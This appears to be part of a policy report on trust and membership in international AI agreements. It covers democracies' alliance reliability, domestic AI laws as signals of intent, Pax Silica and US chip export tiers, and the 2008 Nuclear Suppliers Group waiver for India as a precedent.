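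A competing explanation is that democracies keep their alliances because they are in safer regions. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that peace makes democracy more likely and makes allies less likely to have to fight. Once they account for a state's geopolitical environment, they find democracies no more reliable than other states. They point out that France, a democracy, abandoned democratic Czechoslovakia in 1938. If they are right, the record of democracies in calm regions is a poor guide to how democracies would behave in an AI race, where the temptation to cheat may be strong.

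Estimates of reliability also vary with the years covered and the definition of a kept promise. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews studies estimating that states honored 74.5 percent of their alliance commitments from 1816 to 1945 but only 50 percent from 1816 to 2003, and 41 percent of defense pacts over the longer period. By the same data, the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945. Storm considers this misleading because the data include only alliances that faced a war, leaving out those that prevented one, and count help only if the ally joined the fighting. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) uses updated data and different coding rules and estimates that states honored about two-thirds of the alliances that wars tested. These rates do not separate democracies from autocracies, but they show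 how much a comparison of the two could depend on coding.

The wording of a treaty also matters. Storm gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, under which the United States had promised to defend members only against communist aggression. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, the United States owed Pakistan nothing under that treaty, although it had made a separate bilateral commitment. An AI agreement that limited the compute used in training might likewise let a member comply without showing any restraint, because the member could still make a system more powerful by other means.

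Evidence from outside the security field is mixed. Beth Simmons, for example, found in 2000 that democracies were less likely than other states to comply with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions.

How democracies behave in alliances is limited evidence of how they would behave in AI agreements. When an ally stays out of a war, its voters can see that and punish the government. They cannot punish a government for secretly exceeding a training limit unless somebody finds out. A democracy's reliability in an AI agreement may therefore depend largely on monitoring.

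Political division could also weaken whatever advantage democracies have had. IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* describes a book arguing that polarization erodes that advantage. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin found that signs of political dysfunction in the United States reduced confidence in its deterrence, while stereotypes about the two parties made little difference. According to the University of Oxford's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*, the damage does not depend on which party governs. These findings concern what observers believe, and US commitments may be firmer than they think. But a state that expects its partner to quit an agreement has less reason to restrain itself.

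### US and Chinese AI policy since January 2025

US policy on AI has changed faster than the research on democracies would suggest. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The next month the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under a June 2026 order, the government sought voluntary access from developers to leading models before their release.

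Most of these changes were executive actions, which may explain their speed. Leeds and Mattes attribute democracies' consistency to how these states select leaders and make policy, which limits both the incentive and the opportunity for change. A president who can unilaterally revoke a predecessor's order faces few such limits. An AI agreement ratified by the Senate and written into law by Congress should therefore be more stable than one that rests on the president's authority, though presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties too.

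China's AI policy has been steadier. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on synthetic media and generative AI services in 2023, and those on labeling AI-generated content in 2025. Abroad, it moved from its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 to the founding of WAICO in 2026, and its leaders have called for international cooperation throughout.

This steadiness is weak evidence of reliability. China has had the same leader since 2012, so it has not gone through the kind of leadership change that led other nondemocracies to abandon alliances. It has also had to give up little internationally to maintain its policy, since neither the initiative nor WAICO limits what Chinese developers may train. An observer in 2026 could predict China's next statement on AI governance more easily than Washington's but still not know which government would comply with a limit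 on training.

### Surveillance AI and regime type

Autocracies do appear to have a distinctive reason for wanting facial recognition technology, which is to control unrest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared Chinese local governments' purchases of the technology with records of local unrest. Officials bought more of it after protests, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition technology from China, particularly when they faced unrest at home.

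These studies are good evidence about repression but much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a facial recognition system needs far less compute than a frontier model. A government could put cameras on every street and still comply with a limit on the most powerful systems.

Demand for surveillance might affect an AI agreement indirectly, but the direction is unclear. A ruler who relies on AI to stay in power may resist any outside control over the technology, but may also be especially afraid of a system that nobody can control. Surveillance could also make it harder to interpret a government's refusal of inspections, since the government might be hiding files on its citizens rather than a secret training run. A democracy might similarly refuse inspections to protect its intelligence agencies.

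### Domestic policy as a signal of foreign aims

If a state's form of government reveals little about its intentions, its domestic policies may reveal more. According to Penn State's summary, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, a recent article by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, argues that domestic policies can shed light on a state's intentions without leaving the state open to exploitation by a rival.

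Their model extends the trust game to two rounds. Each state knows only its own type. In the first round, each makes a choice that the other can observe. In the second, they decide whether to cooperate on something important, such as an arms treaty. If the first choice is a foreign policy gesture and trust is very low, a cooperative state won't make the gesture because it expects the rival to take advantage. Neither state then learns the other's type, and both cheat in the second round.

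A domestic choice can avoid this trap if it has enough independence, meaning that its payoff does not hinge on what the rival does. The model measures independence by β, which runs from 0 (the payoff depends fully on the rival) to 1 (it does not depend on the rival at all). Take a cooperative state that gains 1 when both sides cooperate and 0 when both cheat. It loses 0.9 if it cooperates alone and 0.1 if it cheats alone. If it is certain that its rival will cheat, its first-round payoffs are:

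cooperate: β × 1 + (1 − β) × (−0.9)

cheat: β × (−0.1) + (1 − β) × 0

When β is 0.2, cooperating has a payoff of −0.52 and cheating −0.02, so the state cheats. When β is 0.7, cooperating has a payoff of 0.43 and cheating −0.07, so the state cooperates even though it expects nothing in return. The two payoffs are equal when β is 0.45. An exploitative state, which would gain 1.5 by cheating alone, still prefers to cheat in the first round, which reveals its intentions. But if its rival already trusts it a good deal, it may cooperate at first in order to cheat when more is at stake.

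A foreign gesture, such as scrapping some missiles, has to be large enough to convince the rival but small enough to be safe. Independence also removes this tradeoff. Above the threshold, a cooperative state can safely make even a sweeping domestic reform, because the rival can do little to exploit it.

The choice must also be related to the state's foreign aims. A state's choice of speed limit is highly independent but reveals nothing about those aims because it is unrelated to them. McManus and her coauthors find that a moderate correlation is enough, though a stronger one reveals more, and that the meaning of a policy depends on the observer. If Turkey's government expanded the role of Islam in public life, European officials might expect less cooperation from it and Islamist governments might expect more.

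### The Soviet and South Korean cases

The article's main example is the end of the Cold War. In the early 1980s US officials believed the Soviet Union had broken every arms agreement it had signed, so an offer to cut weapons would have persuaded few of them. Mikhail Gorbachev then made changes at home. He released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, relaxed censorship and legalized some private enterprise. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. These changes did not depend much on the American response and impressed officials such as Secretary of State George Shultz. The two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987.

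Kydd, by contrast, treats that treaty as the first important costly signal from Moscow. The timing supports McManus and her coauthors, because some of the reforms and some of the change in American opinion came before the treaty. But Gorbachev also made large concessions in the missile talks, and a single case cannot show whether those would have been enough without the reforms.

In South Korea, repression built American trust in a new military regime. After Park Chung-hee led a coup against an elected government in May 1961, US intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent. Washington waited while Park, without expecting an immediate return, cracked down on communists and began an authoritarian program of economic modernization. He would have wanted these policies whatever the Americans did. By October the US ambassador was reporting that the regime offered "much hope", and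 President John F. Kennedy's administration received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

The South Korean case counts against a democracies-only rule. American officials came to trust Park Chung-hee, a dictator, because his domestic policy matched what they wanted from him abroad. Trust was easier to establish there than it would be with AI, because the United States wanted an ally against communism and did not need Park to give up a weapon he could have developed in secret.

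### What AI laws reveal

Domestic AI laws could be signals of the same kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. China's 2023 rules require companies to get security assessments for certain generative AI services before releasing them to the public, and to keep their output in line with official values.

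| Measure | Cost to the government that adopts it | Independence | What it shows about national AI aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Friction with an industry based largely in California | High | Little, since Washington did not pass it |
| RAISE Act | Some friction with AI companies | High | Little, for the same reason |
| China's generative AI rules | Slower release of public services | Fairly high | A wish to control information |
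| National limit on training (hypothetical) | Possible loss of a lead | Low | Willingness to accept restraint |

The ratings are judgments, but they suggest that the model is hard to apply to AI because the laws a government can safely pass alone often reveal the least about its intentions. Incident reporting makes a country safer whether or not its rival does the same, so even a government bent on dominance might want it. Suppose a cooperative government would adopt a reporting law with probability 0.6 and an exploitative one with probability 0.5. If an observer initially thinks the two types are equally likely, adoption raises the probability that the government is cooperative from 0.5 to only 0.55. For a national limit on training, the adoption probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.05, and adoption would raise the probability that the government is cooperative to 0.86. But a cooperative government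 that distrusted its rival would seldom risk limiting its own training alone, so the absence of a limit reveals little.

The two state laws also reflect the aims of state governments rather than the federal government. An AI agreement would bind the United States as a whole, and the Trump administration has tried to weaken state regulation. The laws do provide information about companies' behavior, because officials in Beijing can read the safety frameworks that American companies publish and compare them with what the companies later do.

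China's rules come from the national government, but they fit more than one motive. A government would require security assessments whether it feared dangerous AI or criticism. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public in China, including internal research models. The rules show that Beijing will accept some commercial delay to keep control of public information, but not whether it would accept a military or strategic delay.

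A more revealing law would apply to the government's own AI projects. If Congress required military developers to meet the same testing and reporting standards as private ones, this would burden a secret program far more than an ordinary one. If the law slowed the work only a little, it would also be fairly independent, because the armed forces have their own reasons to want systems they can control. A similar Chinese law would be harder to believe, since outsiders could not rely on courts or journalists to reveal a violation. China could make it more credible by letting foreign experts observe some of the tests, but that would turn a domestic policy into a foreign commitment and expose China to some of the risk that domestic signals are meant to avoid.

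## Security alignment as the entry test: chip controls and allied AI groups

Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two monarchies that a democracies-only rule would exclude. The United States seems to have chosen its partners in the initiative largely by security alignment, meaning whether a state takes the US side in international security disputes. Alignment is easier to observe than a state's intentions on AI, because it shows in alliances, military exercises and votes at the United Nations. But it may not reveal whether a state would keep an agreement on AI.

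### Davis's theory of discriminatory clubs

In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), the political scientist Christina Davis compares international organizations to social clubs that admit friends and exclude rivals. She argues that states deliberately write vague accession rules, which leave members free to judge each applicant as they like. Members favor applicants that share their security interests and demand fewer reforms from them.

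Davis examined the membership terms of 322 organizations to test the claim about vague rules. Few screen applicants against objective standards or review their policies. Those that restrict entry tend to rely on loose eligibility terms and the approval of existing members. The OECD, for example, is known as a club of rich democracies, but Turkey was a founding member, and Mexico joined in 1994 before it had completed its transition to democracy or reached a high income. Russia first expressed interest in joining in the mid-1990s, and the OECD ended Russia's bid in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

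### How strongly alignment predicts membership

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, measured the effect of alignment in 231 economic organizations between 1949 and 2014. They chose economic organizations because trade and commodity bodies, unlike military alliances, do not have security interests as part of their purpose. They excluded organizations that any state can join, so that existing members in the remaining cases could choose whom to admit.

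The main measure is the share of an organization's members that have a formal alliance with a given state. When that share rose from 15 to 42 percent, the state's probability of membership rose from 35 to 41 percent, after allowing for trade ties and other factors. An alliance with the organization's largest economy raised the probability more, by 12 percentage points. Measuring similarity in UN voting instead gave consistent results. In an AI group led by the United States, a candidate's relationship with Washington would therefore probably matter more than its relationship with any other member.

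States might also form alliances because they already belong to the same organizations. To address this, Davis and Pratt examined 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organizations with their new allies and less likely to join them with their former allies. This makes reverse causation less plausible, but a change of government could still have produced both the new alliances and the new memberships.

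Davis and Pratt then compared a statistical model based on alliances with one based on trade. The alliance model better explained 44 percent of the observations. That figure is less precise than it seems, because each year a state spends inside or outside an organization counts as a separate observation. The comparison also includes only these two models, so a motive that tends to accompany alliances, such as shared values, would count as geopolitics.

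The association with alliances was more than twice as strong in security organizations as in economic ones, and weakest in environmental organizations. Davis and Pratt suggest that organizations that restrict harmful activities have fewer favors to give allies. If so, alignment should matter more in a group that shares AI chips than in an agreement that limits training, unless governments treat the limit as arms control.

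### Whether alignment shows reliability or rewards allies

M2 implies that distrustful states will set a demanding entry condition, but Davis finds that members often leave the condition vague and then relax it for friends. The United States, for instance, encouraged other members of the postwar trade regime to admit Japan without making it remove substantial trade barriers. It also supported South Korea's entry to the OECD even though South Korea wanted to limit its financial liberalization.

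An ally may get easier terms because years of security cooperation give members a record to judge, so they need less further evidence that it is reliable. A powerful state may also grant membership as a favor, to keep its allies loyal or win over wavering governments. Lenient terms fit both explanations, but compliance after entry could help distinguish them. Allies should follow the rules at least as well as other members if alignment shows reliability, but may follow them less well if membership is a favor.

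Davis leans toward the second explanation, though she does not measure what happens after entry. She argues that governments may tolerate cheating by a friend in return for benefits elsewhere in the relationship. The organization may then include members that cannot or will not follow its rules and lack some states that would have followed them.

How useful security alignment is in choosing AI partners depends on what the members fear. A state's long record of siding with them is good evidence that it won't use AI against them. That record is almost irrelevant if they worry that developers will lose control of their own systems, because an ally that thinks the danger is small may exceed a training limit, while a rival that fears an accident may comply.

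### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came close to sorting nearly every country by its access to AI chips. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the rule tightened existing controls on advanced chips and set export and security terms for the spread of AI.

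| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Ireland | Few limits |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | A national cap, with separate allowances for approved companies |
| Bottom | About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Exports generally refused |

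Each middle-tier country had a cap of 50,000 chips, which its government could double through an agreement with the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. The Commerce Department alone decided each country's tier and could change it by amending the rule.

Formal alliances do not explain which countries were in which tier. Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 19 were in the middle tier, while Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was in the top one. The Biden administration described the top tier as partners with strong protections for technology and interests aligned with its own. Part of the test was therefore whether chips sent to a country might end up in China, which is closer to screening for reliability than to rewarding allies.

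In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). A government that had tightened its own export controls to earn a larger quota would have gained nothing under the rule. States have little reason to meet an entry condition if the next administration may withdraw the benefits of membership.

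### Pax Silica's members and terms

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes that statement as a commitment to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. The European Union, which has a binding AI law, signed the main declaration in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the initiative as improving coordination among trusted allies and partners.

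The initiative appears to have no published checklist for entry. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs it, told the Indian news agency IANS that it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group" (IANS's *AI security* (2026)), which is the kind of discretion Davis describes.

Five of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 (Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States) had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. The other five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the capped middle tier. Washington may have come to trust these five more in less than two years, or it may have wanted different things from them. Pax Silica needs investment, minerals and factories, so a rich Gulf state can be a valuable member even if US officials still worry about where chips sent there will end up. India benefited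 from similar flexibility in 2008, when nuclear exporters exempted it from their rules.

Members have so far received more promises than money. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the State Department announced plans for a $250 million fund and up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the fund the government had spent, or whether it had chosen anyone to build the cargo system. Joining can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

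The members have also given up little. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the San Francisco Declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions. A state can hardly cheat on such an agreement, so its membership is little evidence of whether it would keep a stricter one. The clearest threat to a country's place in a US-led AI coalition is the State Department's draft letter of August 2026. Under that draft, a state that joined China's framework would lose its membership, however carefully it managed its own AI systems.

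Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". The number of signatories is growing quickly and the declaration does not name China, but a group built to reduce dependence on China could hardly accept China as a member.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Security alignment mattered less for membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies founded in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network had the same ten members when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

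The network's member governments decide together whom to include. Their institutes share methods and test AI models together, so an institute that left would lose access to other countries' expertise. The network is not a treaty body and does not limit what members' developers may train, so members have few obligations they could be removed for breaching.

Most of the network's ten members are US allies, but Kenya has since also become a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A rule against joining both would force Kenya to choose, and if it chose the Chinese organization, the network would lose its only African member. China is not in the network, although Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the safety institutes in 2025.

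### What losing access to chips costs

The rule that now matters most to Chinese developers took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Overseas data centers had let Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips without importing them.

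Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast, and a company that opposes the controls has a reason to exaggerate their harm. Some data centers may also get licenses or supply too little computing power to need one.

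Controls are also costly for the countries that impose them. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues estimated in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that US export controls on Chinese customers had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. These suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The estimate covers technology exports in general and does not isolate AI chips.

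Outside AI, there is evidence that rivals have the most to gain from admission. Davis cites research by Allison Carnegie showing that a state's trade with its rivals grows substantially once that state joins the world trade regime. This helps explain why excluding a rival can put strong pressure on it, and why governments hesitate to admit one.

### Whether controls buy time or speed up self-reliance

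Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls delay a rival and give it a reason to negotiate, but these aims can conflict. Suppose the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress a year, and a rival makes the same with foreign chips but only 6 months' worth without them. Controls then add 6 months to the rival's lag each year. If the rival learns to make equally good chips after two years, the added lag stops growing at 12 months, and the leader can no longer use access to chips as leverage in negotiations.

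The rival might even end up stronger. If its new chip industry let it make 14 months of progress a year, it would gain 2 months a year on the leader and make up the lost 12 months in six years. A government that expects the most dangerous AI systems within three years might accept that outcome, but one that expects to need China's cooperation for decades would have more reason to keep China dependent on foreign chips.

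China's push to make its own chips began before the controls, though critics sometimes blame the controls for it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. The controls probably made self-reliance more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had few alternatives. Nobody can say how much of the industry's progress the controls caused, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them.

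Their effect on China's motives is harder still to judge. A government that would accept mutual restraint may race if it thinks its rivals mean to keep it behind whatever it does. It may also adopt similar controls. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft came a month before the US rule on remote access took effect. It could have been a response to earlier controls, a bargaining tool or a genuine safety measure.

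China's draft is fairly restrained. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. Still, it shows that China can exclude others too. *Who Joins the Club* (Davis 2025) warns that the United States may later find itself shut out of organizations it no longer controls. But China may not follow the same strategy. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* (Carnegie 2024) points to research suggesting that China uses broad membership to court states with which it has weak ties, whereas Western powers tend to favor their friends.

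Diplomacy has continued despite the controls. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But the controls give the United States leverage only if China believes it could get them lifted. If a rule excludes China because it is a rival, China can get the rule lifted only by changing sides. A license that depended on inspections of the data centers using the chips would give China another way to get the controls lifted, but it would be safe only if inspectors could also find undeclared sites.

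## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 2008 waiver for India

Nuclear trade offers a precedent for making exports conditional on inspections. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which coordinates its members' nuclear export controls, agreed to let them sell India reactors and fuel for civilian plants open to inspectors. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the group's rules had blocked such sales since 1992. The waiver let India take part in the trade without giving it a vote in the group. India applied for membership in 2016 but has not been admitted.

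### What the group controls

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led to the group's creation. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, which showed exporters that civilian technology could be used to make a bomb. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. The group now has 48 members, among them Russia and China.

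The group describes its own rules in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a document circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members control the goods on two lists:

- The Trigger List covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Exporting one triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections in the country that receives it.
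- The Dual-Use List covers items that have other industrial uses but could also help to make a bomb. Members added it in 1992, after Iraq had bought uncontrolled goods for its secret weapons program and used them to build controlled ones.

In 1992 members also agreed to require full-scope safeguards, meaning they would sell Trigger List items to a country without recognized nuclear-weapon status only if it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The rule effectively cut off India, Pakistan and Israel, which could qualify only by opening their weapons plants to inspectors.

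Each government in the group licenses its own exports, and the group's guidelines are not legally binding. But when one member refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the others, and they agree to consult it before approving a similar sale. This matters because the members also compete with each other, as VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) points out. A supplier that refused a sale alone would lose the business, and the buyer might get the same goods elsewhere.

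### How the group admits members

The group takes all its decisions by consensus, so any member can block a new one. In considering a candidate, members weigh several factors, including whether it:

- can supply items on the two lists, or has them pass through its territory;
- follows the group's guidelines;
- has export-control laws that put the guidelines into effect;
- belongs to the NPT, one of five regional treaties against nuclear weapons or an equivalent agreement, and complies with it;
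- supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The treaty factor is the main obstacle for India, but members have not always insisted on the NPT itself. France helped found the group but did not join the NPT until 1992. According to the group's published joining dates, Argentina entered in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, both before they joined the NPT. However, both already belonged to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, while India belongs to no such treaty.

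The consensus rule gives members a reason to be selective. *India's Participation in the NSG*, a paper from an Indian think tank, observes that the group needs members with a common position on proliferation because they must all agree on every change to the guidelines. Admitting a state that disagreed would give it a veto over those changes.

### The US–India deal

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to resume civilian nuclear trade between their countries. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. It would also continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, align its export controls with the group's, and refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, to countries that lacked it.

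US law prohibited nuclear trade with India, so Congress had to act first. Squassoni (2008) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that the Hyde Act of December 2006 let the president waive some of the restrictions after certifying that seven conditions had been met. One was a consensus decision by the NSG to permit supply to India. The IAEA's board approved India's inspection agreement on August 1, 2008, and the United States took its proposal to the NSG three weeks later.

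### The bargaining in Vienna

The group's first meeting on the proposal, on August 21 and 22, ended without agreement. Six countries led by Austria, New Zealand and Switzerland had raised questions, according to the Indian institute IDSA. The conditions under discussion reportedly included a ban on selling India enrichment technology, regular reviews of its conduct, and an automatic end to trade if it tested another weapon. India demanded a "clean" exemption with none of these conditions.

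The members met again on September 4. The next day India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement restating the country's commitments, including "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy). The chief US negotiator, John Rood, later credited the statement with giving the talks momentum, but the six still wanted the waiver to depend explicitly on India's commitments.

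The automatic cutoff was the hardest issue. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) reported that India would not accept it, and neither would Russia or France, which did not want a committee to make such a decision for them. Norway, the Netherlands and others then suggested mentioning Mukherjee's statement in the opening words of the paragraph that permitted the trade. In the final version, members adopted the policy "based on" India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008", and "without prejudice to national positions". This wording allowed the skeptics to say that the trade was based on India's promise not to test, even though India could still say that it had accepted no new condition.

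Accounts differ on who held out longest. Pacific Forum (2019) names Austria and Ireland, reportedly encouraged by China, which also wanted another round of talks. The Arms Control Association adds New Zealand. Lewis (2008) wrote that China had worked behind the scenes to block the waiver and apparently relented only after Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao. All 45 members accepted the text on September 6.

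### What India got without a vote

Under the waiver, members may sell India items from both lists for peaceful use in its inspected civilian plants. They tell one another about the Trigger List exports they approve and can call a meeting if a problem arises. The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) sets no automatic cutoff and requires no regular review of India's compliance.

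Several governments tried to make up for this with individual statements. Japan told the meeting that if India tested, the "logical consequence" would be to end trade, according to Kimball (2008). An earlier article by Varadarajan (2008) describes members assuring one another that none currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment. These statements did not bind the whole group. US law requires trade to end after a test unless the president waives the requirement, so American companies might have to stop selling while foreign companies continued, as Squassoni noted.

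India has no vote on the rules it promised to follow. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that an earlier draft referred to India's "participation" in changes to the guidelines, but the final text provides only for "consultations". This mattered in 2011, when the group restricted enrichment and reprocessing exports to NPT members. Indian officials insisted that a unilateral decision could not affect their waiver, as domain-b's *Jittery Delhi warns NSG against “unilateral” decision* reported, but India could not vote against the change.

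### Whether India kept its commitments

The table compares India's conduct since then with the commitments. Much of the evidence on that conduct comes from Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a regular review of nuclear policy.

| Commitment | Record since 2008 | New with the US–India deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian plants and open them to inspection | Inspections cover 11 power reactors and several other facilities | Yes |
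| Adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information | In force since 2014, but with no right for inspectors to visit further sites | Yes |
| Hold no nuclear tests | None since 1998 | No |
| Withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | No publicly known transfers | No |
| Match the group's export controls | National controls in place, including on unlisted goods | Partly |
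| Work toward a treaty to stop making material for bombs | No treaty exists | No |

India has therefore largely kept its promises, but this is weaker evidence of the waiver's success than it seems. India had not tested a nuclear weapon in the ten years before the waiver, and might have continued to refrain if the waiver had not been granted. Promising to support a treaty that nobody has negotiated also requires little of India. The waiver may still have discouraged testing, since India would now risk losing imported fuel and reactors if it tested.

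The inspections cover only what India declares to be civilian. In 2024 the IAEA concluded that the material and facilities it inspected in India remained in peaceful use, but this conclusion does not cover the military plants. The Arms Control Association considered the Additional Protocol largely symbolic because India would keep running a weapons program outside it.

Kimball, who heads the association, also warned that imported fuel could help India make bombs without breaking any rule. India had little domestic uranium, and if its civilian reactors ran on foreign fuel, it could use more of its own supply for weapons. Both India and Pakistan have enlarged their arsenals since 2008, but they were already doing so before then, so the growth alone doesn't show how much difference the waiver made.

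### How India used its access

India has signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least eight countries since the waiver, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the United States. Trade has often been slow to follow. Australia agreed to sell India uranium in July 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta 2026), and no American company has built a reactor in India since 2008. Russia has done more. In January 2025 it shipped the pressure vessel for the sixth reactor at India's Kudankulam plant.

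India's own laws were part of the reason for the delay, so for much of the period permission to export was not the main constraint. India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* reports that a 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents and an older law on atomic energy had restricted private and foreign investment. India repealed both in December 2025. In August 2026 it published draft rules that would let private companies seek early approval for projects, including partnerships with reactor suppliers, according to Business Standard's *India opens nuclear power sector to proven foreign reactor technology* (2026).

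### Chinese reactors in Pakistan

Critics feared that an exception for India would encourage others. In April 2010, less than two years after the waiver, China agreed to export two power reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT and does not accept full-scope inspections. China argued that the group's rules did not apply because talks on supplying the reactors had begun before it joined the group in 2004. Hiroshima Prefecture questions whether this argument can cover Chinese reactors at Karachi, because China's other claims to the exemption were all for reactors at a different site, Chashma. In June 2023, China and Pakistan signed a $4.8 billion deal for another nuclear plant.

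The waiver probably did not cause China's nuclear trade with Pakistan. China was supplying Pakistan before 2008, and its justification did not depend on the exception for India. But the waiver may have made the trade harder to oppose, because governments that had just exempted their own partner were in a weak position to object to China supplying its partner. The trade is subject to some safeguards, since the IAEA inspects seven power reactors in Pakistan, but as in India, the inspections exclude the weapons program.

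### The bids for full membership

The group began discussing its relationship with India at its annual meetings in 2011. India formally applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. According to DeshGujarat's *NSG indicates no exception will be made in the case of India*, China and several other members opposed India's entry at the annual meeting in Seoul that June because India had not signed the NPT.

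China wanted the group to agree on a formula for all states outside the treaty before considering any one of them. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and later headed the IAEA, circulated a draft in December 2016. Under it, applicants would separate their civilian and military plants, accept inspections at the civilian ones and promise not to test nuclear weapons. A state that entered under the formula would agree not to block other applicants from outside the treaty. India had already met most of the conditions, but the group did not adopt the draft.

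The clause on blocking addressed a real problem, because once India was a member, it could keep Pakistan out indefinitely. Shrivastav reports in *Pakistan’s BRICS Bid Stalls As India Opposes Entry Despite Russia, China Support* that India's opposition has held up Pakistan's bid to join BRICS, which also admits members by consensus. China therefore had reason to link the two nuclear applications, as it reportedly did in private, even if it cared little about the NPT.

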